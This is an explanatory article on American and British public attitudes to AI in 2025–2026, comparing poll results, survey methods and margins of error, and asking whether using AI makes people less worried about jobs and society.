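# Public attitudes to AI: everyday benefits, fear for livelihoods, and who is thought to gain

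## How opinion about AI is measured, and what the measures show

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are the feelings, expectations and judgements that people report about computer systems that can do tasks humans normally do. Researchers study them mostly through surveys, and less often through interviews and group discussions. Research has grown quickly since 2022, when ChatGPT, a program that answers requests in ordinary language, was released to the public. Much of the recent work is American. It covers how people use AI, how they expect it to affect jobs, privacy and prices, and whether they would accept a data centre near their homes. Data centres house the computers that train AI models and run online services, including AI.

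In the United States, use of AI and worry about it have both grown. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About six in ten users, or 30% of all adults, said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. Since 2021 Pew has also asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. The "more excited" share halved over the same period, to 9%.

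### The Pew series year by year

The table gives the percentage of US adults who were more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
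| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

National concern rose by 15 percentage points, 14 of them between the 2022 and 2023 readings. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. Over those same three years, the share of adults who reported using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, according to Gottfried and colleagues. So concern jumped while few Americans had tried the best-known chatbot, and most of the growth in use came after concern had levelled off. The national totals therefore don't support a simple claim that more use brings more worry, or less. Use could still affect worry, since users may have grown calmer while others grew more alarmed, but only a direct comparison of users with non-users can help show whether that happened.

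Overall concern stayed flat while age groups moved in opposite directions, largely offsetting each other. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026, and for the first time a majority of them were more concerned than excited. Concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

One small flaw in the series is that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and said "artificial intelligence computer programs", where it now says "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew still treats the answers as one trend, and the definition is very unlikely to explain the jump, because the 2022 result matched the 2021 result and the jump came later.

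The rise in chatbot use needs similar caution because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. In 2026 it asked whether people use chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the change may, if anything, have lowered the 2026 figure.

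Estimates of how many Americans use AI range from about a quarter to nearly four-fifths, depending on how "use" is defined. Pew's 49% divides about evenly into people who use chatbots daily (24%) and people who use them less often. YouGov (2026) reported in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. In March, 27% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) volunteered that they had never used AI tools, which leaves up to 73% who had. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the broadest question, whether people had used "or interact[ed] with" AI in the past month, and only 21% said never.

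### Samples, weights and margins of error

Pew and Quinnipiac University both use probability samples, which means that they pick people at random from the whole population and can therefore estimate the error in their results. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses, then sends panel members its questionnaires online. Quinnipiac has a computer dial random landline and mobile numbers, and live interviewers ask the questions.

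Some groups answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters weight the responses to correct for this. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent's answers count double. This works only to the extent that the young people who answered resemble those who did not. Annenberg weights by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region.

The margin of error expresses how far a result might stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw. For a percentage p (written as a fraction) and a sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is

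1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √d

where d, the design effect, allows for the precision that weighting costs. Annenberg's summer survey shows the arithmetic. With 1,320 respondents and a result near 50%, the first two terms give 2.7 points. The design effect was 1.67, whose square root is 1.29, so the full margin comes to about 3.5 points. If Annenberg drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within 3.5 points of the figure it would get by asking everyone.

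The margin of error for a subgroup is much larger than the headline one. Annenberg interviewed 213 people under 30, and by the same formula a result for them could be out by nearly 9 points. A change between two surveys also carries the error of both, so two polls with margins of 2.8 points each give a margin of about 4 points on the difference. Pew's movement from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026 is therefore no evidence of a real change, but the 24-point rise among the young since 2021 is far too large to be due to chance. The formula doesn't cover errors that have other causes, such as a loaded question. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, warns in its method note that sampling error is only one source of differences between polls.

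Many polls do not select people at random. They survey volunteers from an opt-in online panel and weight the sample to resemble the population. YouGov works this way. For a poll in May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults, weighted them by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election, and reported a margin of error of 2.7 points. Such a margin is reliable only if the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. They often come close, and opt-in polls can be as accurate as traditional ones at elections.

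Opt-in polls can also be badly wrong. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) traces the worst errors to bogus respondents, people who click through a survey to collect the reward. In one test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Another opt-in poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; Pew asked its own panel the same question and found 3%. Weighting cannot fix this, because a bogus respondent who claims to be 25 is given the weight of a 25-year-old. The errors are concentrated in estimates for young and Hispanic adults and for rare opinions. This is a problem for research on attitudes to AI, because young people's opinions have changed most. A volunteer panel is therefore decent evidence that a worry is common, but poor evidence that a startling view has become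 widespread among people in their twenties.

Survey experiments and focus groups serve other purposes. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups of respondents different wording or information and compare their answers. For example, one group might read that a data centre would bring jobs while another reads nothing. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference in support too large to be chance must come from the text. This holds even among volunteers, although the size of the effect may differ in the wider population. A focus group is a guided discussion among a handful of people. It can show how people connect one worry with another, in words pollsters might not have thought to offer them, but it cannot establish how many people in the country share the view.

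### Five surveys and their wordings

Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), published by the online research and data publication Our World in Data, compares five recent surveys. It includes only probability samples whose pollsters publish their full wording and results. Three of the surveys are from Pew, Quinnipiac and Annenberg. The fourth, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), is a yearly survey that the polling company runs with Bentley University. The fifth is an Ipsos poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The percentages below are for all US adults in 2026.

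| Survey | Date | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, from McClain and Park | June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup and Bentley | May | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55 | not offered | 34 |
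| Ipsos, from ABC News | October | Good or bad for society | 57 | not offered | 42 |

The top three surveys offered a middle answer, such as "equally concerned and excited" or "equal amounts of harm and good". In each, more than a third of respondents chose it, and only 9% to 18% gave a positive answer. In surveys without a middle answer, the positive share was 34% or 42%. The contrast is clearest between Gallup, which offered a middle answer, and Ipsos, which did not. The negative share was 18 points higher in the Ipsos survey, and the positive share was 33 points higher. If the questions were otherwise the same, this would mean that people in the middle choose the positive answer by almost two to one when they have to pick a side. The questions differed slightly and were asked five months apart, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who choose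 the middle answer are really opposed to AI.

Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern in separate questions, and 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned while 35% were very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both. Polls also word questions about human extinction differently. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, Ipsos asked about the level of risk, and 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction, as ABC News reports. The two results are compatible because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people expect AI to threaten human survival.

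But when organisations word their questions similarly, they get similar results. Pew asked in February about AI's effect on society over 20 years, and 40% expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mixture. Annenberg's result for the effect on the country over ten years was almost the same. Pew also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives 64% for a similar question in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. So the differences in the table are probably due mostly to the questions, not to careless sampling.

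Roser concludes that every survey has more negative than positive answers. This is true of the five questions he chose, although most Americans were negative in only three of them. Other questions produced exceptions. Ipsos respondents were about evenly split on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Quinnipiac's poll was also nearly even on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. Republicans also differed from the national balance, telling Ipsos by 51% to 47% that AI is good for society when given no neutral option.

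Americans with strong feelings about AI are mostly against it, and this finding is more consistent across questions than the overall balance of opinion. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 6% were very excited. Even on the personal question, where positive and negative answers tied, 15% said AI was extremely bad for them and 3% said it was extremely good. Many Americans grant that AI does some good, but very few are enthusiastic about it.

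### Two more trends

Gallup and Bentley's series shows a different pattern from Pew's. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 2025, according to Bentley-Gallup (2025). In 2026 it rose to 39%. That 8-point rise is about twice what sampling error would readily produce in samples of that size, but it only returned the share to about its 2023 level, so whether opinion appears to have worsened depends on the starting year.

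Pew's national figure has no such dip, and the reason is unclear. Perhaps people can decide that a technology is doing less damage than they feared without feeling better about it. The trends in the two series are similar for adults under 30. From 2023 to 2026, Gallup's figures for this group are 30%, 27%, 36% and 47%, and Pew's are 42%, 39%, 47% and 55%. Both fall by 3 points and then rise steeply for two years. A single reading from such a small subgroup proves little, but two independent panels with different questions are unlikely to show the same pattern by mistake.

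It is less clear whether younger or older people view AI more negatively. When Pew surveyed people in 2026, those aged 65 and over were slightly more concerned than those under 30. In Annenberg's survey, 47% of the youngest group expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of the oldest. One possible reason for the difference is that Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and only 4% of those over 65 were excited about AI. Older people may feel uneasy about AI in daily life without expecting it to do the country much harm.

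Quinnipiac's polls show the sharpest recent change. In April 2025, 44% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 38% expected more good than harm, and 18% gave no opinion. By March 2026 the figures were 55%, 34% and 11%. The share expecting more good fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the new pessimism may have come from people who previously had no view. Quinnipiac polled different people each time, so the results can't show who changed their answers.

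Annenberg can track changes in individuals' answers, since 1,241 of its summer respondents had also taken part in the spring. Overall, 42% expected a negative impact in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Individual answers changed more. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place on the scale and 0 that the first answer was no guide to the second. Opinions are therefore moderately firm, with many people shifting by a step or two within four months. National concern may also have changed since Pew's last survey in June. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is more recent, from September, but draws on an opt-in panel.

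### Who pays for the question

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying any numbers, by choosing the subject, the wording, what respondents hear beforehand and which results to publish. When a survey asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, those who are unsure tend to agree, which pollsters call acquiescence bias. A sponsor can therefore increase agreement with a view by presenting it as a statement. Introductions may matter as well. Quinnipiac, which has no evident stake in the result, began by describing AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do". That description is fair, but it also makes respondents think about AI replacing people before they hear any question about jobs.

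Pollsters take some steps to limit bias. Ipsos randomly rotates phrases within questions so that neither side always comes first. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly direct the Fox News (2026) poll. The five surveys above also publish their full questionnaires, so readers can judge the wording themselves.

Several useful sources on attitudes to AI have a stake in the results. Anthropic develops and sells AI models, so it gains if the public regards them as helpful and the company as attentive to people's fears. A company that interviews its own users also hears only from people who have already chosen the product. Blue Rose Research works for Democrats and looks for arguments that will win votes, so it has good reason to measure persuasion accurately but less reason to publicise findings that would embarrass its clients. A grocery workers' union benefits from evidence that customers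 dislike the uses of technology in shops that affect its members' jobs and hours. Technology policy groups campaign for or against particular rules, and can use polls showing public support to make their case. These interests don't make the results false, but a sponsored finding deserves more trust when the full wording is public, when an independent probability sample has produced a similar result, or when the finding is unwelcome to the sponsor.

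## Whether using AI makes people less worried

Americans mostly use chatbots for everyday tasks. Gottfried and colleagues report that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information and 25% for fun. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work. A fifth of all adults asked them for medical advice, while 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

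Pew also asked users whether chatbots helped or hurt them in five ways. It published the answers as percentages of all adults, which makes the reported benefits look less common than they are among users. The table converts the answers to percentages of users by dividing them by the 49% of adults who use chatbots. For instance, the 30% of adults who said chatbots help their productivity are about 61% of users. Because Pew rounds its figures, each converted figure could be off by a point or two.

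| Percentage of chatbot users | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their productivity | 61 | 10 | 29 |
| How informed they are | 57 | 10 | 33 |
| Their creativity | 43 | 22 | 35 |
| Their happiness | 16 | 10 | 73 |
| Their relationships | 12 | 14 | 71 |

Most users feel that chatbots help them work and find things out. Few think chatbots make them happier, and opinion on creativity is mixed, especially among the young. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% of adults under 30 said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Among young users, the shares are about 38% and 30%. These are all self-reports, and people who feel more productive may not be. But if people worry less because they feel they benefit, that feeling should be enough even when they are mistaken.

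### The Anthropic Public Record

One large survey finds that AI users worry less. Anthropic (2026) commissioned it as the first in its Anthropic Public Record series. YouGov questioned 51,993 members of its online opt-in panel, aged 16 and over, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It ran a separate sample for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, aiming for about 1,000 people in most of them. It set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state, then weighted the combined results to match the US population.

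Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, but a large sample doesn't remove bias, even with 52,000 volunteers. The panel is probably biased in a way that matters for comparing users with non-users, because everyone on it is comfortable answering surveys online. Its non-users are therefore people who spend time on the internet but don't use AI. Americans who avoid AI because they avoid computers are mostly missing, and their worries may differ.

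The survey listed 20 possible harms from AI. Respondents flagged each one that concerned them personally, then rated their worry about it on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher as worried, so the headline finding that 64% of Americans worry about job loss includes people with only mild unease. The same cutoff applies to users and non-users, so it doesn't create a gap between them. But the resulting figures can't show whether the gap is among people who are mildly worried or very worried.

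Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI. Daily users in the survey were also less worried about "cognitive dependency", which means people coming to rely on AI so much that they can't think for themselves. This worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never used AI at work.

Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Oddly, those who worried about depending on AI were less likely to expect significant disruption (about a fifth did) than those who didn't worry (about a third). Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. That may be right, although people could also find it hard to notice their own dependency.

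### What other surveys find

Independent researchers get the same result on general attitudes, which matters because Anthropic sells AI models. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a probability sample of 1,090 adults in November 2025 whether AI would make American society better or worse over 20 years. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 31% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives said "worse", compared with 47% of weekly users, 63% of occasional users and 65% of people who never used it.

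On jobs, however, the gap can disappear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped its summer 2026 respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month: never (non-users), once to "a few times" (light users), and "many times" or almost every day (heavy users). The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Negative impact expected on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
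| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US as a whole | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |

The margin of error on the difference between the 253 non-users and the 483 heavy users is about 10 points. The gaps on the country and on education are clearly larger than that. The gap on jobs is one point, and adding the margin of error would still leave it below Anthropic's 16 points.

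Differences in the questions probably explain much of the conflict. Anthropic asked people how worried they were, while Annenberg asked what they expected to happen. Someone with a secure job may expect AI to destroy many other people's jobs without worrying much about it. Annenberg's more detailed answers also show a difference between users and non-users. Although both groups were equally likely to expect a negative effect on jobs, 41% of non-users expected a *very* negative one, compared with 26% of heavy users.

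Annenberg had also asked in the spring whether people worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. Heavy users were more likely to be worried (31%) than light users (27%) or non-users (26%), but they were also more likely than non-users to have a job to lose, since 26% of heavy users were not working, compared with 43% of non-users. Among those who were working, the worried shares come to about 42% of heavy users, 39% of light users and 46% of non-users. With so few working non-users in the sample, these differences are well within the margin of error.

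Heavy users are more positive about AI in general and about its effect on education, where they may have seen it help. They are also more likely to expect a positive effect on jobs (16%, compared with 7% of non-users), but just as likely as non-users to expect a negative one. They are no more hopeful than anyone else about privacy.

### Three explanations of the gap

The simplest explanation is that experience reassures people. Anthropic suggests that people who work with AI may learn to use it as an aid and so feel harder to replace, and that they may also discover how much it gets wrong. A survey led by researchers at Rutgers University, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, gives some reason to doubt the second idea. In it, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Yet when asked to judge whether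 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole got 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users may still have learned practical lessons that such a quiz doesn't cover, like when to check a chatbot's work.

Another possibility is selection, meaning that people who were already optimistic about AI took it up first. About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. Nearly two-thirds of them said they try new technology before most others or adopt it early, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic says their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. If so, comparing users with non-users who are equally keen on new technology should shrink the gap. Anthropic asked about both AI use and attitudes to new technology,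 but its announcement gives only the raw difference in worry.

Education, at least, can't explain the gap on job loss. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people who had not gone beyond high school. NORC found that 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives, against 50% of those with a high school education or less. Because more educated people both use AI more and worry more about jobs, comparing people with the same education would probably widen the gap.

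The remaining explanation is that daily users tend to have jobs that gain from AI. A manager who uses a chatbot to draft reports has less to fear than a translator whose clients have started using one. If this is right, users and non-users in the same occupation should worry about equally. The best evidence on occupations, from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), doesn't fit this explanation well. The paper analysed interviews with users of Claude, the company's chatbot. The more of an occupation's tasks people used Claude for, the more often its members feared for their jobs. People in the top quarter of occupations by this measure mentioned the fear three times as often as people in the bottom quarter.

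Speed didn't reassure these users either. Those whom AI had slowed down were fairly anxious, but among the rest, people whose work had sped up most were the most likely to see a threat to their jobs. This makes sense, because an employer may need fewer people if each can finish a task in a quarter of the time. It also counts against the idea that experience reassures, at least on jobs. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic interviewed only people who had chosen Claude and agreed to talk. It had Claude infer their occupations, speedups and fears from what they happened to mention, mostly without asking about them directly. The study also can't show whether these users worried less than non-users, because everyone in it used AI.

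The best test would be an experiment that gave randomly chosen people access to AI and compared their worries with other people's some months later. Differences in optimism or occupation could not then explain the result. None of the surveys above did this. The next best options are to adjust statistically for differences between users and non-users, or to survey the same people before and after they start using AI.

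### A British survey and a survey of public employees

Enock and Margetts (2026) tried the first of these methods in Britain. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, they surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research for pay. When asked separately about benefits and risks, 77% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% must have felt both.

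The researchers then compared people who used chatbots at least weekly with everyone else, holding age, gender, education and political orientation constant. Regular users were less likely to be worried, with an odds ratio of 0.35. This means their odds of being worried (the number who were worried divided by the number who weren't) were about a third of other people's. Given that 70% of the whole sample were worried, this works out at roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of the rest, a gap of about 20 points that age, gender, education and politics don't explain away.

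Enthusiasm for technology could still explain the gap, because the model did not include it. Prolific's members are also unusually likely to have used a chatbot. In this sample 93% had, compared with 58% in Britain according to a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Even among those who were not regular users, about three-quarters had tried one, so the study mostly compares people who kept using chatbots with people who tried them and used them little. Part of the gap may therefore arise because people who try AI and dislike it stop using it, leaving the satisfied ones as users.

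Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public employees in the United Kingdom, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries in March 2025, also through Prolific. About 80% of those who used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, said it made them more productive. The figure among American chatbot users was 61%, perhaps lower because it was not limited to use at work. Among AI users, 16% worried about job security, compared with 23% of non-users, a much smaller gap than Anthropic found. Users were also much more optimistic about AI in their field (75%, against under 40% of non-users). More than 70% of both groups had concerns about security and privacy. Annenberg likewise found American users and non-users about equally likely to expect harm to privacy.

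South Africans were both the heaviest users and the most optimistic. Judging by the rates of use, they made up about 31% of the users in the sample but only 9% of the non-users, so some of the pooled difference in optimism between users and non-users may be a difference between South Africa and Britain. Esnaashari and colleagues report that their comparisons hold in regressions that control for location. However, they did not weight the sample, and they warn that people who were already optimistic may have been more likely to take up AI.

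### Studies that follow the same people

In two small studies, researchers questioned the same people more than once, with conflicting results. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) followed employees of the North Carolina Department of Transportation through an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. All 175 participants answered a survey before they had training or access. The researchers could match 133 of them to a second survey in the final week, and dropped nine who had given the same answer to every item in one of the surveys, leaving 124.

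After using Copilot, these employees mentioned concerns about accuracy and privacy less often but concerns about jobs and skills more often. They also rated the assistant as less useful than they had expected. Using it didn't calm them in general. They seem to have become less worried about things they could check for themselves and more worried about jobs, a concern that a few weeks of use can't settle.

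The researchers also grouped people by their first answers. By the end, 68% of the most enthusiastic had moved to a less enthusiastic group, and 40% of the sceptics had moved to a more enthusiastic one. Some of this would happen even if nobody had changed their mind, because people who give unusually high or low answers one day tend to give more ordinary ones the next time (regression to the mean). A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group. Employees without Copilot might have become more worried about jobs over the same eight weeks.

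The other, longer study found that worry declined. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their attitudes to AI and their dependence on it three times over more than a year. Their average score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17, despite a slight rise between the first and second surveys, and only 23% became more negative. Positive attitudes also fell, from 3.84 to 3.65, while self-rated dependence rose from 6.01 to 6.87. People relied on AI more but felt less strongly about it, which looks more like getting used to it than being won over. As in North Carolina, the results don't show how much of the change came from using AI rather than from other events in the same period.

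Annenberg may already have the data for a better test, because it asked 1,241 people about their AI use and their expectations in both spring and summer 2026. Its published results don't compare people who started using AI between the surveys with those who still did not use it. That comparison would show whose views had changed. Four months is a short time, and only a few people will have started using AI, but the comparison would address the question more directly than another one-time survey.

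On this evidence, selection probably explains much of the gap in general attitudes, and experience may ease some particular worries. There is little sign that using AI makes people less worried about jobs.

### Why more use has not lowered national worry

Suppose, though, that experience does reassure people, and that it explains all of Anthropic's 16-point gap on job loss. Worry across the country should then fall as AI spreads, but not by much. By Pew's figures, 16 more people in every 100 became chatbot users between 2024 and 2026. If each group of new users became 16 points less likely to worry, the national figure would fall by

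0.16 × 16 = 2.56 points

or about 2.6. This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes only from one group growing at another's expense. It is also close to the most one could expect. Anthropic's 54% describes people who use AI at work every day, and many of the new chatbot users do so only now and then. And if selection explains the gap, the effect is zero. When people who were already calm start using chatbots, they count as users instead of non-users, but their worries, and so the national average, stay the same.

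Instead, expectations about jobs got worse. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. The share who said "fewer" rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The spread of chatbots can't have caused this rise just by changing the mix of users and non-users, because users are calmer and adding more of them would lower the figure. Many people must have become more pessimistic. If the added users did lower the figure by the full 2.6 points, it would otherwise have risen by nearly 10.

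That last figure is only illustrative, because it combines two surveys that asked different questions. Pew asked for a forecast about the whole country, whereas Anthropic asked which harms concerned people personally and how much. A person can answer "fewer jobs" without being worried. On a question closer to Pew's, Annenberg found users and non-users about equally likely to expect a negative effect.

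NORC's data allow a similar calculation with a single question. Between August and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 42% to 38%, while the share who used it daily rose from 19% to 21%. If each group had kept its August opinions, the share of Americans who expected AI to make society worse would have fallen by about 0.8 of a point. It actually rose from 51% to 54%, a change small enough to be due to chance in samples of about 1,100 people. So even where users and non-users differ by 30 points or more, a few months of growth in AI use changes national opinion too little for a poll of that size to detect.

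### Adults under 30

Adults under 30 are more likely to use chatbots than any other age group, and two-thirds have heard "a lot" about them, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Yet their worry has grown faster than any other group's, which suggests that using AI does not strongly reassure people. The table shows Pew's figures on chatbot use alongside the trends in concern and expected job losses from McClain and Park. Each cell gives the percentage in 2024 and then in 2026. Pew reworded the question about use between those years, so the growth in use is approximate.

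| Age | Use chatbots | More concerned than excited | Expect fewer jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55 → 66 | 39 → 55 | 61 → 73 |
| 30–49 | 41 → 61 | 47 → 51 | 66 → 74 |
| 50–64 | 25 → 42 | 56 → 47 | 69 → 72 |
| 65 and over | 12 → 23 | 59 → 59 | 58 → 63 |

Chatbot use grew by 11 points among both the youngest and the oldest adults, but concern rose by 16 points among the youngest and did not change among the oldest. Use grew most among people aged 30 to 49, whose concern rose slightly. Only the 50-to-64 group fits the idea that using AI makes people less worried. Its use rose by 17 points and its concern fell by 9, but the share expecting fewer jobs did not fall.

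Many young AI users must have grown more worried, because young non-users can't plausibly account for the whole 16-point rise in concern among adults under 30. Non-users made up about a third of that age group in 2026, so concern among them would have had to rise by nearly 50 points in two years to produce the increase alone.

Young people can be more worried than their parents even if young users worry less than young non-users. In Enock and Margetts's British model, regular users were less likely to worry than other people of the same age. Age had its own effect, with each extra decade lowering the odds of worry by about 12%.

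Young adults may also have more at stake because most of their working lives lie ahead of them. Among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, those early in their careers were much more likely than senior ones to fear losing their jobs to AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the youngest generation of adults was the most pessimistic about jobs. A student who finishes an essay with a chatbot's help may also see how easily it could do the work she hopes to be paid for.

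### Use without approval

Some people use AI because they have to. Rutgers surveyed an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Among those who were employed, 44% used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten people who use AI at work are required to. The requirement seems to be most common in highly skilled jobs. In an earlier wave of the same project, in summer 2025, more than a quarter of employed adults in New Jersey had to use AI, as did 44% of those with graduate degrees. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of both studies, said, "We adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of us."

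Use at work is therefore a poor measure of enthusiasm. When an office makes AI compulsory, even sceptics become users, so a rise in national use may partly reflect employers' decisions. Required use can also bring new pressures. Among the public employees whom Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, about 30% of generative AI users said it had raised expectations of them at work. In South Africa, where half of these users worked with it daily, more than half said so.

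Workers who must use AI also offer a way to test the explanations of the gap, because they did not choose to use it out of optimism, except perhaps through their choice of employer. If they are as calm as people who chose to use AI, experience probably reduces worry, but if they are as worried as non-users, selection is the better explanation. Rutgers asked about both requirements and worry but has not reported the two together. It did find that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Such a small difference would be expected if many daily users had little choice, but "all adults" includes the daily users themselves and many lighter users, which makes any gap look smaller.

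Most people who use AI heavily still want it regulated. In Anthropic's survey, 74% of people who used AI daily both at work and at home wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of all respondents. These daily users were less inclined than the public to slow or stop AI development, but wanted government action in nearly the same areas. The finding deserves some trust because an AI company has no obvious reason to advertise that its best customers want it regulated. In Annenberg Public Policy Center data, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Heavy users were nearly as likely as non-users to oppose a new data centre in their area.

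## How people explain using AI and fearing it

People may use AI and still fear it partly because they are more pessimistic about its effect on society than on themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years. The net score in the table's last column is the share expecting a positive effect minus the share expecting a negative one.

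| Expected effect | Negative | Equally both | Positive | Not sure | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On society | 40 | 31 | 16 | 13 | −24 |
| On them personally | 31 | 27 | 23 | 19 | −8 |

The scores are 16 points apart because the share of people expecting harm was 9 points lower for themselves than for society, and the share expecting good was 7 points higher. The October Ipsos poll, which offered no middle answer, also found a 16-point gap, with net scores of −15 for society and +1 for the respondents themselves. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from one pollster's wording.

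The net personal score of −8 leaves out the 46% of Pew's respondents who expected a mixed effect on themselves or were not sure. Net scores also do not show how many people gave different answers for themselves and for society. At least 9% must have expected harm to society but not to themselves, since 40% expected harm to society and 31% expected harm to themselves, but the true share could be much larger. The personal score is still negative, and few Americans think they will benefit while the country suffers, since only 23% expected a positive effect on themselves.

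Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to harm society and 37% expected it to harm them, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 9 points both at ages 30 to 49 and at 50 and over. The long horizon therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. If it did, the gap should be widest among older people, since a 70-year-old can expect AI to damage a job market that she has already left. Perhaps people think of harms that fall on nobody in particular, such as faked news before an election. They may also know what AI does for them from experience, but what it does to the country only from the news. Pew's two questions can't separate these possibilities.

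### Hopes and fears in people's own words

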